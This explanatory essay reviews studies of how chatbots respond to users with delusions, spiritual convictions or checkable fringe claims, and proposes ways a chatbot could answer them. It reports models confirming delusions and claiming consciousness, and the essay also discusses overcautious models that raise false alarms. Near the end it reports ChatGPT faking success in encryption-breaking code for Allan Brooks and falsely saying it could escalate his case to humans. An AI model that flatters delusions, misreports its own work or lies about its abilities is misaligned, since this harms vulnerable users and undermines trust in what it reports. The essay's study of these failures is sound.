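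*"AI Psychosis" in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) used a much longer conversation. One of the researchers played Lee, a depressed and withdrawn man who gradually becomes convinced that reality is a computer simulation, and GPT-5 Instant wrote the replies. By the end of the 116 turns, it was calling itself Anima, claiming an emerging consciousness and helping Lee keep a log of evidence for the simulation. The team then gave five models either none of this conversation, the first 50 turns or all of it, followed by a test message. In one, Lee proposes to stop his psychiatric medication, and in another he says that his reflection is a malevolent being.

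Human raters, who did not know which model had written each reply, scored the replies from 0 to 3 on four risky behaviours, such as accepting the delusion, and four safe ones, such as questioning it or suggesting help. Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 1.91 for risk and 0.33 for safety across all replies, and Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-4o did not differ significantly from Grok. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 0.26 for risk and 2.41 for safety, and GPT-5.2 Instant averaged 0.12 for risk and 2.35 for safety.

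The earlier conversation made GPT-4o's replies riskier and GPT-5.2's safer. GPT-4o's risk score rose from 0.77 with no history to 2.12 with all of it. It denied being conscious when Lee asked in his first message, but after 116 turns it described itself as "an emergent mind". GPT-5.2's safety score rose from 1.71 to 2.71 after only 50 turns. It treated what Lee had said earlier as evidence about his health. In one reply, it quoted his remark that the chatbot was the only part of reality he was still certain of and called this a red flag.

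Gemini often gave sensible advice but justified it with the user's delusion. It told Lee to keep taking his mood stabilisers, but said this would protect his ability to catalogue glitches in the simulation. This colludes with the delusion, even though the advice is good. If Lee decided that Gemini had misunderstood the rules of the simulation, he would have no reason left to take the tablets.

Grok behaved badly even without any conversation history. When Lee wrote about his reflection in a first message, Grok confirmed that a double was haunting him and prescribed a ritual with an iron nail and a psalm read backwards. In its brief reasoning, Grok sometimes noted that the user seemed to be role-playing, but it never asked him whether he was.

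The improvement in GPT-5.2 and the decline in GPT-5.4 may be compatible, because the studies used different starting points as well as different models. Nicholls and colleagues compared a lone message, which gives a model very little evidence that anything is wrong, with a long conversation. In DelusionEval, the model already had up to 20 messages before the researchers added more. A moderate amount of history may reveal that the user is ill, while a very long one may make the model more likely to go along with the user's beliefs. Claude's scores fit this pattern, since its safety rose from 1.96 to 2.79 after 50 turns and fell to 2.47 after 116. But Nicholls and colleagues collected only one reply to each message at each length, so that small drop could be chance.

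Both teams also sent their messages through the programming interface (API) that software developers use, not through the ChatGPT or Claude apps. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested whether this matters by running 56 conversations of 20 turns with ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5, some through the API and some in the chat window. Two research assistants and GPT-5 graded each conversation. Results in the two settings differed greatly, so API scores are an uncertain guide to what app users see. In the chat window, ChatGPT-5 was less sycophantic than ChatGPT-4o and reinforced delusions less. Kirgis and colleagues also found that conversations with nearly the same average score could develop very differently from turn to turn.

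### When the signs build up slowly

Lee's test messages were mostly alarming, but many people first write something far more ambiguous. Nicholls and colleagues cite earlier studies in which models missed indirect warning signs more often than open statements of crisis. To study this early stage, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 messages, one for each day of a month, and sent them in the same order to 15 models (*How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*).

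On the first day, the user is stressed by work and asks whether companies might be tracking his data. On the second, he has seen advertisements that match conversations he had at home. By the tenth, he asks whether a coordinated effort is targeting people like him to alter their thoughts. He later suspects that technology is influencing his friends, colleagues and family, and the script ends in psychotic thinking.

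Four psychology students rated each reply on a four-stage scale, from taking the message at face value to consistently treating the user's experiences as possible symptoms. The table shows when some of the models first raised the possibility of illness, when they began to do so consistently, and when they first advised the user to use the chatbot less or stop using it.

| Model | First raised illness | Did so consistently | First advised using the chatbot less |
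|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Day 3 | Day 5 | Day 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Day 5 | Day 10 | Day 7 |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | Day 7 | Day 21 | Never |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | Day 14 | Day 24 | Never |
| GPT-4o | Day 22 | Day 25 | Day 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Day 26 | Never | Day 29 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro | Never | Never | Never |

Over the month, the four models in the last row gave fewer factual answers and more emotional support, as if responding to the user's decline, but they never suggested that he might be ill. Someone in his position might find such replies comforting and see no reason to consult anyone else.

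Sterna and colleagues also criticise Claude Haiku 4.5 for reacting too early. On day 3, the user writes that he slept badly, kept thinking about being watched through his devices, and wonders whether companies can track people closely enough to influence them. Plenty of healthy people could write that after reading an article about privacy. Asking about his sleep would have been reasonable, but Haiku described a clinical problem and told him to step away from the chatbot.

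Their criticism of GPT-5.1 is more debatable. They class it as recognising the illness without protecting the user, because it never told him to step back. This is a reasonable criticism, since the chatbot was by then part of the delusion, but he might have had nobody else to talk to. Claude Opus 4.5 seems to have combined warmth with regular advice to take a break, though the raters agreed poorly about warmth. Each model also went through the script only once, and the user's messages did not change in response to the replies.

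### The same distress, with and without a delusion

A chatbot could fail a deluded user because it does not notice his distress, or because it notices and does nothing useful. In *Lost in Delusion*, Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026) designed a test to separate the two. They created 30 fictional users based on 40 reported cases, with beliefs about a sentient AI, emotional dependence on an AI, or a spiritual mission. Another language model played these users in 16-turn conversations. Each user had two versions, one with the delusion and one with the same level of distress but no delusion. In both versions, the distress grew until the user spoke of harming himself or someone else.

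The team ran 4,200 conversations with six models. A language model scored the replies on the three measures from *The Psychogenic Machine*, and its scores agreed well with human raters' scores. When the user had a delusion, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 confirmed it at least partly in fewer than 5% of replies. Llama-3.3-70B did so in 41% of replies, and three smaller models that anyone can download did so in 53% to 61%.

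The smaller models also offered less help to deluded users. In the final, most dangerous phase, OLMo-3-7B directed users to help in only 8.3% of its replies to deluded users, compared with 37.2% of its replies to others. Yet when asked to rate the distress in these late messages, the models rated it moderate in 88% to 99% of messages from deluded users and 94% to 100% of messages from the others. Aquilina and colleagues call this a "recognition-intervention gap".

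The researchers think the gap grows as the model accepts one delusional premise after another. In the conversations with delusions, long runs of accepted premises went with fewer offers of help (a correlation of −0.44). In those without delusions, the correlation was slightly positive (0.26). Emotional validation went with less help about equally in both. This fits what therapists say about collusion, that the specific danger lies in accepting the belief rather than acknowledging the feeling. But a correlation does not establish that accepting premises caused the failures. A model that is bad at handling delusions might accept premises and withhold help for the same underlying reason.

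### Assessing the belief before replying

Aquilina and colleagues then tried to make the four weaker models safer without retraining them. In the version that worked best, the model answers in three steps:

1. It reads the conversation and judges whether the user holds a delusional belief.
2. It writes a recommendation for how to respond.
3. It writes the reply with the judgement and the recommendation added to its system prompt.

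The user sees only the reply. For comparison, the team also tried assessing distress instead of delusion, leaving out the assessment or the recommendation, summarising the conversation first, and using a fixed safety instruction.

The team reports the effects as odds ratios, where 1 means no change. Assessing distress alone worked well for users without delusions, with an odds ratio of 0.36 for enabling harm. For users with delusions, this ratio must be multiplied by 2.69, which gives about 0.97, or almost no benefit. A model can correctly conclude that someone is distressed and still reply as if the delusion were true.

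Assessing the delusion and adding a recommendation was the only method that clearly reduced confirmation of delusions. With this method, the odds of confirmation in the delusional conversations were 0.40 times what its effect in the matched conversations would predict. If it had no effect in the matched conversations, a model that had confirmed a delusion in half its replies would now do so in about 29%. Assessing the delusion without a recommendation also appeared to reduce confirmation, but the effect could have been due to chance.

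The method also increased how often the models directed users to help, but they still did so less often for deluded users than for the others. The odds of such a reply were 0.43 times as high for deluded users as for the others without the method, and about 0.71 times as high (0.43 × 1.65) with it. The difference between these two ratios could be due to chance.

The first step is a serious weakness because the smaller models were bad at recognising delusions. Llama-3.1-8B wrongly detected a delusion in 62% of messages from users who were distressed but not deluded, while OLMo-3-7B missed the delusion in 80% of the messages that contained one. The team did not test the method on users with harmless but unusual beliefs. A model that so often mistakes distress for delusion seems unlikely to do better with someone who says that God answered her prayer.

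Another reason for caution is that the simulated user reacted to each reply, so conversations that began alike soon differed. The measured effects therefore combine the effect of the method itself with that of the direction each conversation took. The team also left Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 out of the main comparison because their safety scores were already close to the best possible and a preliminary check showed little change. The result therefore mainly concerns weaker models that people run themselves.

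When the model summarised the conversation before answering, its odds of directing users to help fell to 0.61 times the baseline, perhaps because it had just repeated the delusion. If OpenAI extends its safety summaries to psychosis, it should therefore check whether they record "the user believes newscasters read his thoughts" or "newscasters read the user's thoughts".

### What developers report

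Developers also run their own tests. Anthropic measures whether its models encourage user delusions, among other behaviours, in its system cards, the technical reports it publishes with new models. According to Nicholls and colleagues, the card for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, reported marked improvements over the previous generation. OpenAI likewise reported that GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 handled mental health and emotional over-reliance better. Google's safety documentation for Gemini 3 Pro focused on catastrophic risks rather than psychological harm to users.

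The companies reported these results themselves and chose both the tests and what to publish. Independent tests also generally show improvement in newer models. Claude Sonnet 4 never recognised the illness in the 30-day script, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised it on day 6, and GPT-5.2 did far better with Lee than GPT-4o. But newer models are not always better. In DelusionEval, Claude Opus 4.7 endorsed delusions about as often as the older and much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 are among the newest models in these studies, but their developers have since released newer ones.

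### Would a needlessly alarmed chatbot pass?

A chatbot that answered every message with "I'm worried about you. Please see a doctor" would be useless to most people, but it would never endorse a delusion. It would get perfect safety scores from Aquilina and colleagues. Nicholls and colleagues would give it the lowest possible risk score, and probably a respectable safety score for its concern and referrals.

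To catch such a chatbot, a test needs benign controls, meaning conversations that look unusual but in which the user is well. Examples are a churchgoer who says that God spoke to her, a novelist whose character hears newscasters answering his thoughts, and an employee who has found a real tracker in his car. The point is easy to see with two hypothetical chatbots:

| | Urges deluded users to get help | Urges healthy users to get help |
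|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 95% | 80% |
| Chatbot B | 85% | 5% |

B distinguishes between the two groups very well and A barely does, yet A would rank first in a test with only deluded users. A would also raise far more false alarms than B, since the great majority of people who use chatbots are not psychotic.

None of the studies described here includes such controls, though some partly meet the objection.

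| Study | What it compares delusional conversations with | Does it penalise too much caution? |
|---|---|---|
| *Characterizing Delusional Spirals* | Nothing; the team excluded logs without signs of delusion | No |
| *DelusionEval* | Nothing; the team chose stretches with harmful behaviour | It counts refusals but does not mark them down |
| *"AI Psychosis" in Context* | The same test messages with less history | No |
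| *Lost in Delusion* | Equally distressed users without delusions | Partly; it also scores dismissiveness and unwanted advice |
| *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* | Nothing, though the first messages are fairly ordinary | Partly; the researchers fault Claude Haiku 4.5 for reacting too soon |

Aquilina and colleagues say that no earlier evaluation of mental health safety had paired delusional conversations with matched ones without delusions. If they are right, the objection also applies to *The Psychogenic Machine* and *LLM Spirals of Delusion*. Their own controls show that Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 respond to delusions and not only to distress. But a distressed user who talks about self-harm needs help whether or not he has a delusion, so these controls cannot show how a model treats someone who needs no help. Their empathy scores suggest that caution can make a model more dismissive.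 Claude Haiku 4.5 was about as safe as GPT-5.5 but more dismissive of users' emotions, scoring 0.71 against 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 2.

Another test penalises chatbots for overreacting by diagnosing the user. Reese, Zeneli and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, ask a judging model whether a reply validates the user's delusion and whether it labels the user or the belief as psychotic, paranoid or a symptom. But the judge's instructions say that the user is showing signs of psychosis, so this test too measures how tactfully a chatbot treats people who are ill, without testing whether it can recognise people who are well.

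That second question also conflicts with the 30-day study. Sterna and colleagues' raters gave higher marks to a model that described the user's experiences as possible symptoms, while Reese and colleagues count this as a fault. Clinicians disagree about how openly a chatbot should mention illness, and each test's scoring reflects one side of that disagreement.

Nicholls and colleagues' judgements raise a similar problem. When Lee's first message said that he was an administrator of the simulation, GPT-5.2 treated this as a metaphor and offered to help him turn it into a creative manifesto. Nicholls and colleagues count this as a failure to intervene. It was a poor reply to Lee, but a chatbot cannot tell from a single message whether the user is Lee or a science fiction fan who would have been glad of the offer. They also criticise Claude for saying in early replies that it was uncertain whether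 it had any inner experience. Philosophers disagree about this, so an uncertain answer may be the right one for a student, even if Lee needed a firmer one.

The failures these studies found still count as failures, even without controls. Telling a frightened man that a double is haunting him through the mirror is a bad reply, no matter how the same model treats churchgoers and novelists. The good scores of models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 are harder to interpret. There is some evidence that these models do more than apply blanket caution, since both were milder when given only a single message and became firmer as the signs of illness accumulated. But the conversation also became longer and stranger as Lee got worse, and the models may have been responding to that.

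A better control would not be hard to write. The simulation hypothesis is a respectable topic in philosophy, and a student could discuss it with a chatbot for 50 turns while sleeping well, seeing friends and finishing an essay. Researchers could give the models her conversation as well as Lee's and end both with the same question. A model that could tell the two cases apart would urge Lee to see a doctor and help the student with her essay.

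## How should a chatbot answer a spiritual conviction?

Like many religious beliefs, Lee's belief in a simulation is unfalsifiable, because any evidence against it could be part of the simulation. When a user writes "My dead mother is with God", a chatbot cannot justify answering "true" or "false", even after a web search.

Some unfalsifiable claims are more credible than others. Nobody can disprove that an undetectable goblin moves the furniture at night and puts it back before morning, but there is no reason to believe it, and a chatbot can say so. Belief in God is different because thoughtful people have argued about it for centuries and still disagree, so a chatbot that gave a verdict would be claiming knowledge it doesn't have.

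What it can honestly say depends on the kind of claim.

| Claim | Honest reply | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared doctrine: "My dead mother is with God" | What the user's religion teaches | She asks whether it is true, or talks about joining her mother |
| Personal experience: "I felt a presence" | Accepts that the user felt it and leaves the cause open | The experiences become frequent or frightening, or the user stops sleeping |
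| Commission: "I have been told to act" | Cannot confirm who gave the instruction, but can discuss the act | The act is dangerous or hard to undo |
| Claim about the chatbot: "You are a spirit speaking to me" | Explains what the software is and cannot do | The user obeys its replies, or takes its denials as proof |

### Answering inside a framework

A chatbot can answer many religious questions without taking a position on the belief behind them. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, gives the example of a user who asks what a tarot card means. Claude can explain the meaning without discussing whether tarot predicts anything, because the context makes it clear that Claude is describing the practice. The user can still ask Claude directly whether tarot has predictive power. Anthropic wants Claude to take more care where harm is possible,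 as with alternative medicine.

The same reasoning applies to the bereaved daughter. If she asks which prayers Catholics say for the dead, the chatbot can list them. Reminding her that nobody has proved heaven exists would hurt her and add nothing she doesn't already know.

If she then asks "But is she really with God?", a description of Catholic teaching no longer answers her question. People can test tarot predictions, so the chatbot should say that there is no good evidence that the cards predict events. It has no comparable finding about her mother, but it can say that it doesn't know and offer to go through the reasons people believe or doubt that she is with God. Anthropic also considers it dishonest to give deliberately vague answers to placate someone, so "I can't know" is acceptable only where it is accurate.

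The framework also fails when someone is about to act on it. Suppose a user draws the Death card, and the chatbot correctly tells her that readers usually take it to mean change. She replies that she will therefore cancel her operation. The chatbot now has to step outside tarot and tell her that the card contains no information about her operation. If the daughter writes that she wants to be with her mother, she may be expressing grief or thinking of suicide, so the chatbot should ask her directly whether she is thinking of killing herself. Comforting her with a description of heaven would be faithful to her religion but could be very dangerous.

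The tarot example works partly because people wrote down the cards' meanings long before the conversation. A private sign has no such meaning, so a chatbot that interprets one has to make something up. When ChatGPT told Shah and Morrin's patient that they had completed "Level 1 of Enlightenment", the claim came from no religious tradition. ChatGPT was inventing a framework, though its reply may have looked like an answer within an existing one.

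### Simon and the candle wax

People who see private signs sometimes lead successful lives. In *Spiritual Experience and Psychopathology*, Jackson and Fulford (1997) argue that experiences a psychiatrist would probably call psychotic can be spiritual and essentially benign. Their best-known case is Simon, a 40-year-old Black American lawyer from a Baptist family.

*Simon's Story* (Fulford, 2022) describes a man whose career was going well until colleagues threatened him with legal action. Simon prayed at a small altar at home and afterwards found that candle wax had marked certain words and letters in his Bible. He took this as a message from God. For about 18 months he received more revelations in melted wax, and thoughts came into his head that did not seem to be his own. He concluded that he was "the living son of David". He carried photographs of the wax, and it didn't upset him that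 most people were sceptical of them. He won his court case and went on to have a successful career.

Jackson and Fulford conclude that neither the form nor the content of a spiritual experience shows whether it is an illness. They think the difference lies in how the experience fits into the person's values and beliefs. They compare medicating someone for a spiritual experience to treating political dissidents as if they were ill, but they also call it negligent to leave someone who is ill untreated.

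Fulford (2011), in *Neuroscience and Values*, applies two diagnostic manuals to Simon's case. Under the ICD of the time, Simon's revelations suggested schizophrenia or another psychotic illness. The fourth edition of the DSM also required a decline in work or social life for schizophrenia, and Simon's work had improved. Fulford infers that by the DSM's standard he had a spiritual experience. That goes too far, because the DSM also includes delusional disorder, in which a person may function well apart from the effects of the delusion. Fulford makes a stronger, more general point that calling a change in someone's life a decline is partly a value judgement, and that people disagree more about what makes a life go well than about what makes a heart work well.

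Marek Marzanski and Mark Bratton objected that good functioning cannot distinguish spiritual experiences from pathological ones. According to Brett's summary in *Spiritual Experience and Psychopathology* (2002), they argue that some experiences religions accept as spiritual are distressing or disabling, such as the mystics' "dark night of the soul", while other experiences feel good and help people function without being spiritual. Brett largely accepts this but thinks functioning may still be informative over a longer period, since a breakdown can come before a renewal.

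A chatbot usually has to reply before anyone knows the outcome. If Simon had described the wax to a chatbot on the first night, the chatbot could not have known that he would win his case. His victory is also weak evidence that the revelations guided him well, because he said he was innocent and might have won without them. Lu, Lukoff and Turner, in *Commentary on “Spiritual Experience and Psychopathology”*, note that all three of Jackson and Fulford's detailed cases turned out well. These cases show that such experiences can be harmless, but they don't show how often that happens.

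### Illness and meaning as separate questions

The anthropologist Roland Littlewood, in another *Commentary on “Spiritual Experience and Psychopathology”*, asks why an experience must be either spiritual or pathological. He regards both as labels that societies apply, and suggests asking separately whether each fits, so an experience could be both.

Scrutton's *Psychopathology AND religious experience?* (2024) defends a similar view from within Christian theology. Its main example is Abeo, a patient of the psychiatrist Mohammed Rashed. Abeo was a 29-year-old churchgoer in London who began to hear God speaking to her. She stopped working, withdrew from her friends and fasted to cleanse her soul, until someone found her confused in a public place. Doctors diagnosed an acute psychotic episode and treated her against her will. She stopped reporting the voice and accepted that she might have been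 ill, but Rashed describes her afterwards as "unmotivated and indifferent".

Scrutton suggests that treatment combined with spiritual guidance might have left Abeo with a sense that her life had meaning. She admits that nobody can be sure, because the illness or the medication could also have caused her apathy. But the guidance seems unlikely to have done harm, provided that it did not encourage more fasting.

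As with the car tracker, a chatbot can consider whether someone needs help without deciding whether her claim is true. *Spiritually significant hallucinations* (2024) likewise recommends that clinicians separate diagnosis from spiritual meaning, and find out whether the person's beliefs have changed quickly and whether her community shares them.

If a user writes "I felt a presence in the room after the funeral", a chatbot can accept that he felt it, ask what it was like, and leave the cause open. Scrutton cites a review by Alexander Moreira-Almeida and Adair de Menezes Júnior, which says that a healthy religious experience tends to be brief and occasional, fits the person's background, does not isolate him, and may at first leave him wondering whether it was real. A chatbot could use these signs to choose good questions, but they would make a poor test. Simon might well have failed such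 a test, because he had 18 months of revelations whose meaning his Baptist family and friends did not understand.

When a user reports a divine commission, the chatbot has to judge the act itself. It cannot verify either "God told me to forgive my brother" or "God told me to stop eating", but it can encourage the first and should try to prevent the second. Other choices fall between these because they are legal but risky, such as giving up a good job to become a missionary. Anthropic wants Claude to respect a person's right to make such choices while expressing any concern. A priest or imam who knows the user can often judge better than a chatbot whether a calling makes sense within the religion. Abeo's pastor in London had already told her father that he thought her practices were harmful.

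Weaker models also seem to do worst with commissions. Of the three kinds of delusion that Aquilina and colleagues simulated, spiritual and messianic ones drew the most agreement and the most reinforcement of harm.

### "You are a spirit speaking to me"

Chatbots have often encouraged the belief that they are sentient. All 19 users in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* had mistaken ideas about whether the chatbot was sentient, and in all but one of the logs it claimed feelings or implied that it was sentient. One reply read, "This isn't standard AI behavior. This is emergence." Newer models may be less likely to make such claims. A research assistant working with Kirgis and colleagues noted that GPT-4o had claimed consciousness and told the user to "stay with me". Another comment noted that GPT-5 avoided claiming consciousness.

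A chatbot can correct mistaken beliefs about what it is and how it works. It can explain that it is a program made by a company, that it generates text from its training and the conversation, and that it cannot read the user's mind or contact the dead. The user may answer that a spirit chooses the words. Nothing could disprove that, but the words have an ordinary explanation. If the user has read that other people's chatbots also talk about awakening, the chatbot can explain that models learn from human writing, which contains plenty of mysticism. Pollak and colleagues point out that some models drift towards such themes when they talk to each other without human steering.

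The chatbot cannot settle whether it is conscious. The philosopher Uwe Peters (2026) writes in *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* that most experts see little or no evidence that current chatbots are conscious, while some consider the evidence inconclusive. Anthropic says it is uncertain whether Claude might have some kind of consciousness. What a chatbot says about its own consciousness is poor evidence either way, because it learned from people's descriptions of their inner lives and its developers trained it in how to talk about itself.

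Even if a chatbot were conscious, that would not make it a spirit or let it know what God wants, so it can be clear on those points while admitting uncertainty about consciousness. It could say, "Nobody knows for certain whether systems like me experience anything, and most experts see little or no evidence that we do. Either way, I'm a computer program, and I have no messages for you from the dead."

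Not everyone who calls a chatbot conscious needs this reply. Peters distinguishes ten attitudes behind the statement, from pretence to bizarre delusion. Someone who enjoys imagining that a companion chatbot has feelings may know that it is a game. A newcomer may sincerely believe the chatbot is conscious because the conversation seems human, and change his mind when he learns more. Peters would refer a user whose statement expresses a delusion to a mental health professional, but he does not think an irrational belief always needs correcting, since some users may feel less lonely because of it. That is a reason for a friend to let the subject drop, but it does not justify the chatbot making false claims about itself when the user sincerely asks.

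Corrections sometimes fail. Pollak and colleagues describe an "anti-Garland test", named after the writer of the film *Ex Machina*, which a chatbot passes if it repeatedly denies being conscious and the user decides that it is conscious and lying. Such a user would take another denial as more evidence of lying. The chatbot should state the facts once and then ask about the user's life, including whether they are sleeping and what they think the spirit wants them to do.

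### When everything seems meaningful

Some users have no definite belief to discuss and may write "Everything is connected and I'm about to understand it". In *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence*, Pollak and colleagues argue that AI is unsettling people's basic assumptions about what a mind is and whom to trust, and can leave them feeling that everything is significant and urgent. They compare this to what psychiatrists call delusional mood, in which the world seems full of hidden meaning before any particular delusion has formed. They also liken it to the experience of some people with temporal lobe epilepsy, who write at great length about religion or the cosmos and feel that a revelation is near.

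Pollak and colleagues do not equate such states with psychosis, and think some people may benefit from them. The danger is that a chatbot can supply an explanation at once. They draw on the anthropologist Tanya Luhrmann, who found that members of charismatic churches at first have to imagine both sides of their conversation with God. They experience God's voice as their own and learn only over months to hear it as coming from outside. A chatbot provides the other side immediately, and there may be no pastor or congregation to notice if the person is becoming unwell.

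The paper is an essay rather than an experiment. It describes clinical delusions as the visible extreme of a much wider change in the population, but does not measure that change. Some members of online "spiral" communities, which share ideas about digital awakening, trace their own awakening to April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o unusually sycophantic. Nobody has yet established how many people the update affected in this way. The paper does cite one useful polling figure, that about 10% of adults believe AI is already conscious. This is another reason the cultural exemption is hard to apply to that belief. Two of the paper's three authors have received research funding from OpenAI, and the third works for Google's parent company.

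Even if the wider theory is wrong, its comparison with delusional mood suggests that when someone feels on the verge of a revelation, a chatbot should not propose what the revelation is. The chatbot can ask when the feeling began and how they have been sleeping, and encourage them to tell someone they trust before they decide what the feeling means.

### The same conviction on two nights

On Sunday a woman writes: "God spoke to me while I was praying. He said He is with me and I shouldn't be afraid. What would other Christians make of that?"

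A good reply might be: "It sounds like that meant a lot to you. Many Christians would see it as an answer to prayer, and some would talk it over with a minister. What had you been afraid of?" This answers her question accurately without confirming that God spoke. Nothing in her message suggests that she is ill. The study of Druids and Hare Krishnas showed that people can hold unusual religious beliefs very firmly and be well.

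On Tuesday she writes: "He spoke again. He has healed me, so I'm stopping my lithium tonight."

The chatbot still can't check whether God spoke to her. But lithium is mainly used to treat bipolar disorder, so she may be at risk of mania, and stopping it suddenly can bring on a relapse. The chatbot could reply: "I can't know whether God spoke to you, but stopping lithium suddenly can make people seriously ill, even if they feel well now. I urge you not to stop it before you've spoken to a doctor, and to call an out-of-hours service tonight if you can't reach yours. How have you slept since Sunday, and is there someone who could be with you this evening?"

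She may answer that she feels completely well, but that is also how she would feel if the lithium were working. She may say that taking it shows a lack of faith. The chatbot can truthfully tell her that many Christians believe God works through medicine. It should not tell her that God wants her to take her tablets, because it does not know that, and she could stop taking them as soon as she heard God say otherwise. Gemini made a similar mistake when it told Lee to keep taking his medication so that he could go on cataloguing glitches.

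If she had asked on Sunday for a prayer thanking God for His comfort, the chatbot could have written one. On Tuesday, a prayer thanking Him for curing her would strengthen her reason for stopping the lithium, so the chatbot could instead offer to write a prayer for courage to talk to her doctor.

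## How should a chatbot answer a claim that someone else could check?

A claim is locally unverifiable if someone could check it but the chatbot cannot do so within the conversation. For example, if a user writes "My formula breaks the encryption that banks use", a cryptographer could test the formula in an afternoon. Many fringe theories are locally unverifiable, as are most claims about being followed or watched. A woman's claim that God spoke to her while she was praying is different, because nobody can check it.

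Answering the claim about the formula with Girgis's "hard to confirm" leaves out the most useful fact, which is that someone else could confirm or refute it. What a chatbot can check itself depends on the product. A chatbot that can run code can test a program, and one with web search can find out whether a company exists, but neither can look under a car.

### A procedure for checking

Suppose a user writes, "My landlord lets himself into my flat when I'm out. My things keep moving." Some landlords do this. People also forget where they left things, and some people become convinced of intruders who don't exist. A chatbot can help without deciding which of these is happening:

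1. **Split the claim into parts.** Things have moved, someone came in, it was the landlord, and he wants to frighten the tenant. Each part could be true without the next.
2. **Check what it can.** It can look up whether landlords in that country must give notice before a visit.
3. **Say what it cannot check.** It has not seen the flat and does not know who has keys.
4. **Agree what would count either way.** If a camera facing the front door records the landlord coming in, he has been coming in. If things still seem to move during two weeks in which the camera records nobody, there is probably another explanation.
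5. **Name an independent person or test.** A friend could watch the recordings, and a tenants' advice service would know what to do with them.
6. **Help with the practical need without confirming the cause.** A polite letter asking for notice before visits accuses the landlord of nothing. A new lock, if the lease allows it, keeps out anyone who has the old key.

The fourth step, asking the tenant what an empty recording would mean, has to come before anyone looks at the recordings. Afterwards, a tenant who is sure of the answer can explain an empty recording by deciding that the landlord must have known about the camera. If he says beforehand that an empty recording would prove nothing, the chatbot learns something about how he holds the belief, though he may have a good reason, such as a back door the camera doesn't cover.

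Looking for evidence can also turn up a cause nobody had considered. A carbon monoxide leak can make people confused and forgetful, so this tenant should also buy an alarm.

### Allan Brooks and the formula

Allan Brooks was a 47-year-old recruiter living outside Toronto, with no history of mental illness. In May 2025, he watched a video about pi with his eight-year-old son and then asked ChatGPT to explain the number. DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*, a reprint of a New York Times investigation, reports that he went on to spend about 300 hours over three weeks in conversation with ChatGPT, which produced more than a million words.

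Early on, Brooks said that mathematics seemed to take a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional world, and ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful". The two then developed "chronoarithmics", a theory in which numbers change over time, and Brooks came to believe that it could break the encryption that protects payments and private messages. He had doubts throughout and asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times, and it reassured him each time.

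Some of what he believed was easy to test. The tests below are illustrations, but the claims come from DT Next and from the journalist Anthony Milton's *Man vs. Machine* (2026).

| Part of the belief | A possible test | What ChatGPT claimed |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers change over time | Write a definition exact enough for two people to calculate the same answer | The idea was "revolutionary" |
| The theory helps with the knapsack problem | Try it on published problems whose best answers mathematicians know | It was leading to an entirely new approach |
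| It breaks standard encryption | Decrypt a message that someone else encrypted | A simulation had succeeded |
| It decodes a message from space | Give astronomers the data and the method | It had decoded one |
| Security agencies are watching him | Hardly anything he could do himself | Surveillance was "now probable" |

The knapsack problem is to choose items with the highest possible total value without exceeding a weight limit. In Brooks's theory, the items' values and weights could change over time. That is a different problem, so even a correct solution to it might not solve the original. Terence Tao, a UCLA mathematician who looked at the work for the reporters, noticed a similar shift between the technical and everyday meanings of the same words.

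The encryption claim was much easier to test, even for people who didn't understand chronoarithmics. A friend could pick a random ten-digit number, encrypt it with standard software, keep the key secret and send Brooks only the result. His chance of guessing the number would be one in ten billion, so if he came back with the right one, the method would deserve urgent attention. If he couldn't, he would have no reason to believe that it broke encryption.

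One expert did offer Brooks a test of this kind. At ChatGPT's urging, Brooks had written to security agencies and cryptographers, and only this expert replied. Milton reports that the expert sent him puzzles to crack with his theory and then stopped responding. ChatGPT told him the others were silent because his findings were so serious. By that reasoning, both a reply and silence would confirm the discovery, so nothing could count against a claim that could have been checked. The silence meant very little, because busy experts ignore most unsolicited messages.

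He could have asked for a test in his messages. ChatGPT prepared disclosure packages for him, and in one message he announced that his system had "successfully breached" modern encryption standards. He needed help writing to experts, and a chatbot could have given it honestly by suggesting something like, "I have a method that I think may break this cipher. Would you send me a short encrypted message to try?"

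Four of Brooks's friends saw screenshots and were enthusiastic, but they couldn't check the work as an expert could. They knew no more about cryptography than he did, and the screenshots showed them ChatGPT's confident account of it. His older brother, who visited and told him to snap out of it, was a better judge of how he was doing. When Brooks told ChatGPT that his brother suspected mania with delusions of grandeur, it listed reasons why he was not experiencing such delusions and offered to help him write a simpler version of the story for his brother.

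### False claims about its own work

Brooks could not program, so he had to rely on ChatGPT's account of what its programs had done. According to DT Next, ChatGPT began by writing real programs to attack encryption, but when these made little progress, it faked success. Tao says that when language models are asked for code to verify something, they will often "just cheat".

ChatGPT also made false claims about its own abilities. It told Brooks that it could work on its own while he slept. After he stopped believing the illusion and demanded that it report itself to OpenAI, it answered that it would "escalate this conversation internally right now" and that people would review it.

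Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, read the whole conversation with Brooks's permission. Landymore, in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis*, summarises his finding that ChatGPT could neither trigger a human review nor see whether an automatic system had flagged the conversation. ChatGPT's claims to the contrary were convincing enough that Adler, who had worked at OpenAI for four years, wondered whether the company had added the ability since he left. Despite his expertise, he could not settle the question from the transcript and needed to ask someone with access to the system. Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation shows how quickly*, reports that he asked OpenAI, which confirmed that it had not added the ability.

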